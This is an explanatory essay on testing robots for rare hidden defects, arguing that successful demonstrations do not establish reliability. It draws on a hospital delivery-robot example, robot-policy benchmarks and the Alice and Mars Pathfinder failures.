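# Testing robots for hidden failures, and why successful demonstrations do not establish reliability

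## How robots fail, and the terms used to test them

Engineers test robots to find out how often, and in what circumstances, they will fail, preferably before anyone depends on them. Most people first see a robot in a demonstration, which is one or more successful runs of a task such as folding a shirt, crossing a room or carrying a parcel to a door. Even an honest demonstration can miss a defect, because some defects cause trouble only when several unusual conditions coincide, and a handful of runs seldom includes that combination. Engineers who worked on telephone systems, aircraft and spacecraft encountered this problem well before mobile robots became common, and much of the vocabulary of robot testing comes from them.

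### A robot as many programs running at once

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a repeating cycle. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners collect raw data, which software uses to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planner then selects an action and a path, and a controller converts the path into motor commands. The robot's movement changes what the sensors register next, so on each cycle the robot can correct for a slipping wheel or a newly opened door.

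In practice, separate programs handle the parts of this loop, each running at its own pace and using the latest data it has. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the flight controller about 200 times and the path planner about 10, while the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. A planner that relied on that map alone could be working from data half a second old. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 0.7 metres in that time.

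Many robots pass data between these programs with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework that laboratories and companies widely use. Each program is a "node", and a single robot normally runs a network of many nodes, according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024). A node publishes messages on a named channel, a "topic", whenever it has something to send, and the messages wait in a queue whose length the developer chooses. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), which describes the framework's second version, notes that this design helps testers, because a developer can watch the messages on a topic by adding another node that subscribes to it, without changing the existing programs. But the design does not by itself make a receiving program check how old a message is.

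Engineers can use machine learning at almost any point in the loop. A learned policy is a controller trained on data to map sensor readings, and sometimes instructions, to actions. It may replace only the planner, or it may handle every step from camera image to movement, as vision-language-action models do when they turn images and a spoken or written command into motions. Gammelli and colleagues place current robots on a range from hand-designed pipelines to fully learned systems, and add that a learned system must still perform the functions of the separate stages in some form.

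In a pipeline, an engineer can often read the estimated position of a person and compare it with the true one, but a learned policy may not store that estimate anywhere an engineer can read it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that mathematical tools can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. With these larger networks, testers have to treat the network as a black box, varying its inputs and observing its outputs.

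### An invented delivery robot, and the chain from fault to failure

The example used throughout is an invented wheeled robot that carries medicines and meals along hospital corridors. One node publishes the positions of nearby people, and a planner node reads those messages and sets the robot's path and speed. Each delivery counts as one run. The robot fails only when a position message arrives late just as a person steps into its path. Late messages and people stepping out each occur in 1 run in 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, each run has one critical moment at which either event, or both, can happen.

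If the two events are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the robot fails in

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of its runs. Independence is a real assumption here. A crowded corridor could put more people in the robot's way and also give the detection software more objects to process, which would slow its messages. If late messages were ten times as common in the runs where someone steps out, the robot would fail once in 100,000 runs.

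Testers need to distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the three terms in a way that fits the delivery robot well. A fault is a defect or breakdown in a part. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone outside the system can observe.

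In the delivery robot, the chain starts with a programmer who wrote the planner to use the newest position message it has without checking the message's age. That omission is a fault. It is dormant in nearly every run because messages arrive on time. When a message comes late, the planner keeps using an old record of the corridor. If someone has stepped out in the meantime, the record shows an empty corridor where a person is standing, which is an error. The robot keeps its speed and hits the person, which is the failure. If nobody has stepped out, the next message overwrites the old record and no one notices. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many errors disappear in this way, because the system never uses the wrong data or replaces it in time. A hidden defect is a fault of this kind, present from the start but harmful only under particular and usually rare conditions.

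The late message is a failure of the position node, which delivered its output at the wrong time. For the planner, the same message is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues say that problems normally spread this way, with one component's failure becoming the next component's fault. They also hold that an external fault can do damage only if the receiving component already has a weakness that lets it in. An engineer could therefore repair this robot either by making the messages arrive on time or by making the planner slow the robot when its position data are old. Which of the two problems people call "the" fault is partly a matter of judgement, and the 2004 definition allows for that by defining a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error.

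### Reliability, safety and robustness

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time, or a stated number of runs, under stated conditions. On the independent figures, the delivery robot has a reliability of 0.999999 for a single run. Software can also have a reliability, even though it does not wear out and a programming mistake is either in the code or not. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software receives varying inputs, and the harmful ones arrive at irregular times. The probability of failure therefore depends on how often those inputs occur as well as on the code.

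Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a robot can be safe without being reliable. Suppose a second delivery robot stops permanently whenever its sensor data are unclear. Half of its trays never arrive, but it harms no one as long as the trays hold lunches rather than urgent medicine. A third robot might deliver every tray within its time limit but pass frail patients at speed, with only a hand's width to spare. This robot is unsafe, but it still counts as perfectly reliable if its specification covers only deliveries and time limits.

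Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, insist on this separation because engineers often assume that a system made of reliable parts will be safe. They point to the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, which crashed although its landing legs and software worked correctly. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she traces the assumption to older electromechanical machines. Engineers could test those machines exhaustively and remove design errors before use, so broken parts were the main cause of accidents. They cannot test software-heavy systems this thoroughly.

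Robustness is the ability to keep acting acceptably when inputs or parts are abnormal. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word a little more narrowly, for faults that come from outside the system.) The original delivery robot is not robust against late messages, because it fails whenever one coincides with a person in its path. It is still highly reliable, but only because that coincidence is rare. A robot can also be robust but unreliable. For example, it might slow down when its data are stale and cope with a dead wheel sensor, but still get stuck at the lift doors twice a day.

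### What a test result depends on

All three properties are defined for particular operating conditions, so a figure such as 0.999999 means little unless those conditions are stated. Operating conditions are the range of places, lighting, weather, people, objects and loads the robot has to handle. For the delivery robot, they might include wet floors and visiting hours but exclude car parks.

The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in real use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, developed the idea for software. They list a program's inputs with their relative frequencies and then choose test cases in the same proportions. These proportions can change the result of a test. Suppose that half of the robot's deliveries take place at night, when nobody ever steps out, and half by day, when someone does so in 1 run in 500. Someone still steps out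 in 1 run in 1,000 on average. If a team tested only at night, it would never see the robot fail, even though a hospital that used it only by day would face a failure rate of 1 in 500,000, double the average.

A useful profile is hard to write. Researchers at the *15th International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering* objected that the usual definition, a list of a program's operations with their probabilities, is too limited to represent how people use most industrial software. The same objection applies to robots. "Carry a tray from the kitchen to ward 4" may be a hospital robot's most common operation, but that entry doesn't record whether the corridor is crowded.

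A person or program must also decide whether each run passed, using a rule that testers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect, and they compare any practical oracle with an imaginary perfect one. An oracle is "sound" if every run it passes was acceptable, and "complete" if it passes every acceptable run. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner calls the corresponding mistakes a miss, when a bad run passes, and a false alarm, when a good run does not.

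If the delivery robot's oracle is "the tray arrived within ten minutes", a run in which the robot clips a visitor but still arrives on time will pass. Adding a bump sensor reading to the oracle would catch that run, but it might also fail a run in which a nurse leaned on the robot. Barr and colleagues report that in most industrial testing a person still has to check the results by hand, which is practical for fifty runs but not for a million.

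A test oracle usually takes its rule from a specification, which may itself be wrong, so engineers separate verification from validation. Corso and colleagues describe verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate.

Suppose the delivery robot's specification is "Stop whenever a position message shows a person within one metre." The planner meets this specification even when messages arrive late, because it stops once a message shows a person. Verification would succeed, but the robot would still hit someone. Musa and Ackerman define a failure as an output that departs from the requirements, so by their definition the planner has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues compare the behaviour with what the system is for, so they count the collision as a failure and place the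 fault in the specification. Their usage suits robots better, since few specifications will list everything that can happen in a corridor. However, people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and may then disagree about whether it was one.

Validation also has to cover the robot's environment. As Corso and colleagues point out, a requirement such as "do not collide with pedestrians" concerns the pedestrians as well as the vehicle. A bench test of the planner alone therefore cannot show whether the vehicle meets the requirement.

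### What "high-stakes" means

A use is high-stakes when a single failure can injure or kill someone, or lose an entire mission. The tolerable failure rate is then far too low for people to notice by watching. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) reproduce reliability targets from Musa that get much stricter as the potential harm increases.

| Consequence of one failure | Target, failures per hour | Average time between failures |
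|---|---|---|
| About \$100 | $10^{-2}$ | 100 hours |
| About \$1,000 | $10^{-3}$ | 6 weeks |
| One or two deaths | $10^{-6}$ | 114 years |
| Hundreds of deaths | $10^{-9}$ | 114,000 years |

These are one engineer's rules of thumb, but Butler and Finelli give failure probabilities of a similar order for life-critical systems, between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours.

The delivery robot does not meet such targets, although it looks reliable. If it makes ten deliveries an hour, one failure in a million runs is $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, ten times Musa's limit for an accident that kills one or two people. Not every collision with a slow robot would be fatal, but a fall can be very serious for a frail patient. At ten hours a day, a single robot would fail about once every 27 years on average, and a nurse who watched it every day for a year would have less than a 4%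 chance of seeing a failure. A thousand such robots in a thousand hospitals would together hit someone about every ten days.

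## What a successful demonstration shows

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot can do the task in at least one set of circumstances. A buyer usually needs to know whether it will do the task nearly every time in the circumstances it will meet at work. The video provides little evidence of this, because a robot that fails half the time and a robot that fails once in a million runs can produce the same video.

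Suppose hospital managers watch the invented delivery robot make 50 deliveries. The chance that they see it hit someone is about 1 in 20,000. They can fairly conclude that it can carry trays along a corridor, but they have learned almost nothing about whether it fails once in ten thousand runs or once in a million.

To get from the demonstration to a claim of reliability, the managers would have to accept five premises:

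1. The team reported every attempt.
2. The robot acted without hidden help.
3. The conditions of the demonstration represent those of real use.
4. The team ran enough trials to support the failure rate it claims.
5. The system that the hospital will use is the one that the team demonstrated.

An honest demonstration can leave any of these questions open. The number of trials matters more than people tend to expect. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90% success over 70 runs is compatible with a true rate between 80.5% and 95.9%. Like any such calculation, this one assumes that the 70 runs were all the runs and that nobody helped the robot.

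### Attempts that nobody reported

If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that works only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99% chance in 44. A team with an unreliable robot can therefore almost always record a successful demonstration if it makes enough attempts.

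This also limits what a viewer can infer from a clip. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time is 9.9 times as likely as that one to succeed on a single attempt. If each team announces one attempt and films it, a success is therefore some evidence of reliability. If each team may film up to 44 attempts and release the best, both robots will almost certainly produce a successful clip, and the clip barely helps the viewer tell them apart. A string of successes has the same weakness if the team chooses when to stop filming. A robot that works half the time will produce five successes in a row after 62 attempts on average.

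Outsiders can seldom count the attempts that a demonstration leaves out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the abilities of autonomous robots in 2026, describes most robotics demonstrations as short, heavily edited clips. It also found that companies had sped up footage, in some bedroom-tidying videos by as much as ten times. Such editing can make halting movements look smooth. Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose robot policies, has shown a robot tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but Epoch notes that the robot often fails on the first try. A video that began at the second try would leave out that failure.

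Uncut recordings are better evidence than edited ones. The robot maker Figure released an hour of continuous footage of a humanoid sorting packages at about a quarter of a human worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. DYNA Robotics reported a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no human intervention, which implies about five bad folds. But a company can record ten such sessions and publish only the best one.

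### Help that the audience cannot see

In October 2024 several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the unveiling of the company's Cybercab. Elon Musk told the guests that Optimus was "not a canned video" and "not walled off". According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), it seems "pretty clear" that people were controlling the robots remotely (teleoperation), and Tesla "apparently" hired them because its software could not do the job. If so, Musk's two statements could still be true. The event was evidence that the robots' arms and hands can serve a drink, but because a person was part of the system, it did not show how often the software alone would succeed.

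Teleoperation need not be deceptive. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months and that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. A buyer who knows about such help can treat it as a running cost. Undisclosed help makes a robot look more reliable than it is. If a robot succeeds unaided in 99% of runs and an operator secretly rescues 90% of the others, the audience sees a 99.9% success rate.

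A team can also help the robot by preparing the setting before the run begins. Epoch describes a robot at Berkeley that positions planks for a simple IKEA shelf. It handles one type of plank, the last plank has purpose-built handles, and a person drives all the screws. In videos of Zippy, a cooking robot, people have already peeled and cut the ingredients. Physical Intelligence's robot folds shirts that someone has already buttoned. It has also unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so Epoch suspects the company trained it on that particular lock.

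None of these preparations is dishonest if the viewer can see it, but even a small, well-meant one can remove the conditions in which a robot fails. If a staff member walks ahead of the delivery robot and asks visitors to keep to the wall, nobody steps into the robot's path. Its defect then cannot cause a collision, whether the demonstration lasts for 50 deliveries or a million.

Some of the most striking robot performances use no remote control or misleading editing, yet still lead people to overestimate what the robots can do. At a televised gala in Beijing in February 2026, humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree danced and did backflips without remote operators. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most work because "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow or a bag of crisps, by contrast, changes shape when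 a robot grips it. We can safely assume that a person who can do a backflip can also pick up a can of drink, but for a robot the can may be harder. Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people automatically make the same assumption about robots, and that many start-ups exploit this to raise money.

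### What robots could do reliably in 2026

In its review, Epoch went beyond demonstration videos to assess how reliably, how fast and in how many settings any autonomous robot could do each of fourteen tasks. It sorted the tasks into five stages, from early research to production deployment.

| Task | Stage | Evidence on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | No attempt at the full task. 100% with four rigid connectors in the open; the battery maker CATL claims 99% for connectors on flexible cables |
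| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | No success rate; fragments only |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | 83% for threading shoelaces; about 52% on average across a set of hard tasks that included using a key |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% over one uncut hour |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99%, possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists |
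| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear for most systems |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | No success rate; visible spills |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No success rate; separate subtasks only |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No success rate; many cases needed a remote operator |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans, 99.4% for napkins |
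| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Not measured directly; Epoch infers that it is high |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Operators report that it is high, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
| Maneuver underwater | Production | No published rate; Epoch infers well above 99% |

The last three tasks are mainly navigation, and companies have deployed robots for all of them, at least in pilots. The other eleven are mainly manipulation, or handling objects, and only picking warehouse items has reached production. Epoch's explanation is that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to real robots.

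A simulated test from November 2026 shows the same contrast with different controllers. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that nine general-purpose AI models each directed a virtual Unitree humanoid. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they racked five dishes in total, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

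The reliability figures in Epoch's table vary in quality. Companies measured several of them on their own robots, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews. For underwater vehicles, Epoch reasons that customers would not have kept using an unreliable machine for years. That reasoning is sound for failures frequent enough to annoy a customer but much weaker for rare ones. Aethon's T3 robots already find their way around multi-floor hospitals, much as the invented delivery robot does, and Epoch infers high reliability from sustained use of such machines. Sustained use would expose a robot that failed once in a hundred runs, but probably not a defect as rare as the invented robot's.

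"Production" can also mean different levels of safety in different settings. Vulcan works in an area that people do not enter, so when it drops something, the usual result is a damaged product.

### What happens when the scene changes slightly

Epoch found that the biggest obstacle between demonstration and deployment was transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places outside the training data. It advises against assuming transfer unless a developer has shown it. Researchers can measure part of this problem with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Developers train a policy on recorded examples of the tasks, then test it on the same tasks. Strong policies now succeed more than 95% of the time.

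In 2025 two studies altered the scenes to find out what those scores meant. One of them, *LIBERO-PRO*, concludes that results above 90% largely reflect "rote memorization" of the training set. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the LIBERO-PRO protocol changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself, with 200 runs for each combination of task group and change. NVIDIA criticises simulated benchmarks in general on similar grounds, arguing that when developers train and test a policy in the same simulated environment, a high score shows only that the policy has memorised the setup.

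*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven features of the scene. The table gives the paper's success rates, in per cent, for OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned with a different method.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
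| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Noise in the camera image | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes together | 15.6 | 69.6 |

Unfamiliar backgrounds hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but it failed about two times in three when the arm started from an unfamiliar position. A viewer could not tell either fact from a video of a successful run.

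Newer policies do better on altered scenes, but their success rates still fall considerably. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one trained policy on the original and altered scenes without retraining it. The policy succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 runs on the original scenes (96.75%) and 8,027 of 10,030 on the altered ones (80.03%), so failures became about six times as common. On the tasks that involve recognising different objects, it succeeded in all 500 runs on the original scenes but failed in about one in six altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy's success rate fell from 98.2% to 87.8%, which was the best overall result on the altered scenes in its comparison.

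If these policies had only memorised their training scenes, they would probably have done far worse than 80% or 88%. The claim that they rely on rote memorisation therefore looks too strong, although LIBERO-PRO's changes, which include changing the task, are in some respects more demanding. The altered scores do not predict performance in a kitchen or a hospital, because the researchers chose the mixture of changes and a real workplace may have a different one. The comparison does show that a policy can succeed in 500 out of 500 trials and still fail 17% of the time in scenes that a person would regard as much the same.

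### Why long tasks are harder than short ones

Most demonstrations last no more than a few minutes, while much useful work takes hours. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failed step ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability $p^n$. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time.

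| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, the robot can fail on no more than about one step in 10,000. A video of a single successful step would look the same for every row of the table.

Both assumptions behind this calculation can be wrong. Failures may cluster rather than occur independently. If every step fails on the 1% of days when the camera is dirty, and none fails on other days, the robot completes 99% of its tasks, not 37%. A failed step also need not ruin the task. Suppose the robot always notices a failed step and can try it once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability $1-0.01^2=0.9999$, and the 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time. Teaching the robot to recognise its own mistakes then achieves as much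 as making each step a hundred times more reliable. This helps only when the mistake is reversible, which is one reason Epoch regards cooking as hard, because timing matters and a burnt egg can't be restored.

Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark released in November 2026, tests AI models on both single tasks and whole jobs. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that the best of nine models completed 46 of 80 single tasks (57.5%), each starting from a prepared state. The same model completed 5 of 16 whole jobs (31%) when it controlled free-floating grippers. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated robot with a body and two arms.

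If each step succeeded 57.5% of the time independently, three steps in a row would succeed only 19% of the time. The model did better than that on whole jobs, if the two tests are comparable. Its failures may have clustered in the harder jobs, or it may have recovered from some failures, but sixteen jobs are too few to tell. The drop to zero with a body had a separate cause, the limits of real joints and arms, which the floating grippers did not have.

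### How long reliability takes

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, has made the best-known case that demonstrations mislead people about how soon robots will be ready. In a September talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) proposes that after a laboratory demonstration of a task, the technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years. On that schedule, a robot would reach the delivery robot's rate of one failure in a million runs about forty years after its first demonstration.

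The rule includes the time engineers need to learn a technology's limitations, so part of the improvement comes from knowing where not to use the robot. Brooks expects manipulation to be slow because physical contact limits the pace. He argues that newcomers think robotics is about specifying motions, when the real problem is deciding what forces to apply and when. He lists mapping, path planning and avoiding moving obstacles among the mature abilities, which fits Epoch's finding that navigation is ahead.

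Many developers expect much faster progress. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* compares two forecasts from 2025. In March, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called general-purpose humanoids "a few-years-away problem". In September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Each man has a commercial interest in his view, since Nvidia sells computing hardware for robots and Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots.

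Some recent demonstrations give grounds for optimism. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, which he believed would require an advance in the state of the art. Three and a half months later Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, a pace Holson called "wild". Developers attribute such results to foundation models, which learn from large, varied datasets before they are trained on a particular task. According to Epoch, the Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models trained for single tasks over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, and the foundation model did at least as well on nearly every task.

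The disagreement is about whether this kind of training also speeds up the later stage, from a first success to a dependable one. Physical Intelligence succeeded in only 52% of its attempts at Holson's tasks, mostly at a quarter to a tenth of human speed, and it used 176 recorded examples for the sock alone. To reach 99.9%, it would have to cut its failures by a factor of nearly 500. DYNA's results are more encouraging. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the results were acceptable. But towels are simple and uniform, and a 99% success rate still means ten times as many failures as Brooks's threshold allows. The evidence supports Brooks's claim that a long stretch of work follows a demonstration. However, his figure of ten years for each additional nine of reliability is a rule of thumb from his own long career, and his slides include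 no data on how regularly past technologies have followed it.

### When a demonstration becomes a test

A robot's first success at a task can prove that its motors, sensors and software are sufficient for something people had thought out of reach. It can also show investors and researchers where further work might be worthwhile. Physical Intelligence's results were stronger evidence than most because an outsider had chosen the tasks beforehand and the public could learn the success rate as well as watch the successes.

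A demonstration differs from a test mainly because the team can choose which results to show and leave human help undisclosed. In a test, the team fixes the tasks, the number of trials and the rule for success before it starts, then publishes every outcome. This prevents it from stopping at a lucky moment, relabeling a bad run as practice or showing only the best clips. The team also discloses every human intervention.

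A robot evaluation can be very small. On armnet, a public website, anyone can submit a policy for 20 runs on a real two-armed robot, which has to press a green button and then a yellow one. The apparatus scores each run automatically, and visitors watch the runs live. *RoboArena*, a larger project, collected more than 600 paired comparisons of seven policies at seven academic institutions. The evaluators did not know which policy they were watching.

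*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is larger still. It tested five vision-language-action policies and three general-purpose AI agents on four kinds of robot, using full-time operators in places such as homes, libraries, food courts and factories. In its blinded "Open Track" trials, two policies attempt the same task one after the other, with the same robot, objects, starting arrangement and time limit. The team made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites between September and October 2026.

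In a second "Fine-tune Track", the team trained the vision-language-action policies on 100 demonstrations of each task before testing them. Even after this training, none of the policies completed any of the five tasks set for the G1, a humanoid from Unitree, the company whose robots had done backflips at the gala. The policies' average progress through those tasks ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

On the other three kinds of robot, Open Track rankings were a poor guide to which policy would do best after the extra training. Rankings also differed greatly between kinds of robot. A good result is therefore evidence about the particular version and robot that produced it, and showing that the deployed system is the one tested requires separate evidence. The team had collected those 100 demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so the later scores measure performance in a familiar place.

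Nguyen and colleagues pledge 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an announcement by the project's partner Hugging Face that the partners plan to publish every run, including failed attempts. If they do, outsiders will be able to recount the successes and look for help that the scores don't reflect. However, paired comparisons are better for ranking policies than for measuring how rarely any of them fails. The 5,699 comparisons amount to 11,398 runs. If every run had been a delivery by the invented hospital robot, the chance of seeing its defect cause a collision would have been only about 1%.

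## Defects that stay hidden until rare conditions coincide

In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through streets with live traffic. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered Alice, a Ford van with ten cameras, eight laser scanners and 25 processors. Fifty students and researchers had spent 15 months building and testing it. It had driven more than 300 miles by itself without exposing a defect that later made it perform badly at merging into traffic. According to Murray and Wongpiromsarn in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, Alice failed to qualify for the race because of this poor merging.

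### How Alice got stuck in an intersection

Each vehicle had two attempts at each of three qualifying tests. In the merging test, it had to turn left across a junction into a stream of ten to twelve cars with human drivers, then keep circling for half an hour. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, reports that one vehicle, Alice, behaved unsafely in both attempts and almost caused a collision. Alice stopped and started in the middle of the intersection, at the corner of a sharp turn.

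Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) trace this behaviour to a loop:

1. While Alice was moving slowly, its path planner produced a path with a sharp left turn.
2. To protect the steering hardware, Alice's low-level control limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed. The van could not follow the path and drifted away from it.
3. A separate program, reactive obstacle avoidance, braked hard whenever Alice came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. It now braked because of the drift.
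4. The planner drew a new path from where the van had ended up, and this one needed an even sharper turn.
5. Alice set off again from a low speed, could not follow the new path either, and the cycle repeated.

A little geometry helps to explain why braking made things worse. In a later mathematical model of the van, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, replace the limit on the steering rate with a simpler one, a maximum steering angle proportional to speed. If $L$ is the distance between the axles, $v$ the speed and $\delta v$ the largest angle allowed at that speed, the tightest circle the van can drive has radius

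$$R_{\min}=\frac{L}{\tan(\delta v)}.$$

Suppose $L=3.5$ metres and, as an invented value, $\delta=0.1$ radians for each metre per second. At 5 metres a second the van can turn in a circle of radius 6.4 metres. At 1 metre a second it needs a radius of 35 metres, far more than most junctions allow. Drivers normally slow down for a tight turn, but doing so left this van unable to make one.

None of the three programs had malfunctioned. The planner searched for a way to complete the merge, the steering limit protected the steering, and obstacle avoidance slowed a vehicle that had left its path. Wongpiromsarn's remedy was to make the planner account for the low-level controller's limits.

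### Why 300 miles of driving missed it

The team had tested each component separately, against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the other components and the surroundings. For example, someone testing a planner might assume that the van can follow any path the planner produces, while someone testing a controller might assume that the planner will produce only paths the van can follow. Both tests can pass even if the planner sometimes produces a path the van can't follow. Unless the engineers write these assumptions down precisely, nobody can check whether each component meets the assumptions made about it.

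Tests of the whole vehicle could have exposed the loop, and Wongpiromsarn mentions thousands of hours of simulation as well as the 300 miles. But the loop occurred only when a low speed, a sharp turn and a braking command came in the right order. Distance is a poor measure of how often a vehicle meets such a combination, since miles of open road add to the total without including any slow left turns.

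The loop was not rare in every setting. It appeared in both attempts at the merging test, which consisted largely of the manoeuvre that triggered it. A defect that nobody has seen in months can appear almost immediately when the operational profile changes.

The accounts of Alice's successes differ. Murray and Wongpiromsarn's project report says the van completed two of the three tests. The thesis says that in one of those two, which involved right of way at junctions and a surprise roadblock, Alice handled the junctions and U-turns correctly but ran out of time.

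Some defects stay hidden because they appear only when parts that work individually interact. Others depend on exact timing, an unusual input, or something that builds up over a long run. These categories overlap. The hypothetical delivery robot fails when a message arrives late just as a person steps out, so its defect involves timing, a rare input and an interaction between two programs.

### Timing, and the resets on Mars Pathfinder

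When several programs run at once, the order in which their steps happen can vary from run to run. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. A test run covers only one of those orders, and the next run may repeat it.

NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997, had a defect of this kind. A few days after landing, its computer began to reset itself. The trouble involved tasks of three priorities, where the operating system always runs the most urgent task that is ready:

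- A low-priority task that handled weather data took a lock, which stops two tasks from using the same resource at once.
- A high-priority task that distributed data around the spacecraft needed the same lock and had to wait.
- Medium-priority tasks, which did not need the lock, then became ready. They outranked the weather task, so it could not run and could not release the lock.

The high-priority task was therefore waiting for less urgent tasks, which programmers call priority inversion. Another task checked at regular intervals that the data distribution had finished. If it hadn't, that task treated the delay as a serious fault and reset the computer, which postponed the rest of the day's activities to the next day. Engineers reproduced the problem on a replica on Earth in less than a day. They then sent up a small change that switched on priority inheritance, an option that temporarily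 gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock.

Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, wrote afterwards that the team had seen such resets before landing, but could not reproduce them and gave priority to the landing software. He added that the team had tested only up to the best data rates it expected. The rates on Mars were better still, and the extra activity made the bad ordering more likely. The researcher Mike Jones circulated a different account after hearing a talk by an executive of the operating system's maker. In that version, the engineers attributed the resets to a hardware glitch.

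According to both accounts, the failure had occurred in testing and nobody could explain it. A failure that can't be repeated still counts as a failure, though it is easy to set aside. If a robot resets once for unknown reasons in 1,000 hours of testing, the natural first estimate is one reset per 1,000 hours, and failing to reproduce the reset in an afternoon hardly changes that estimate.

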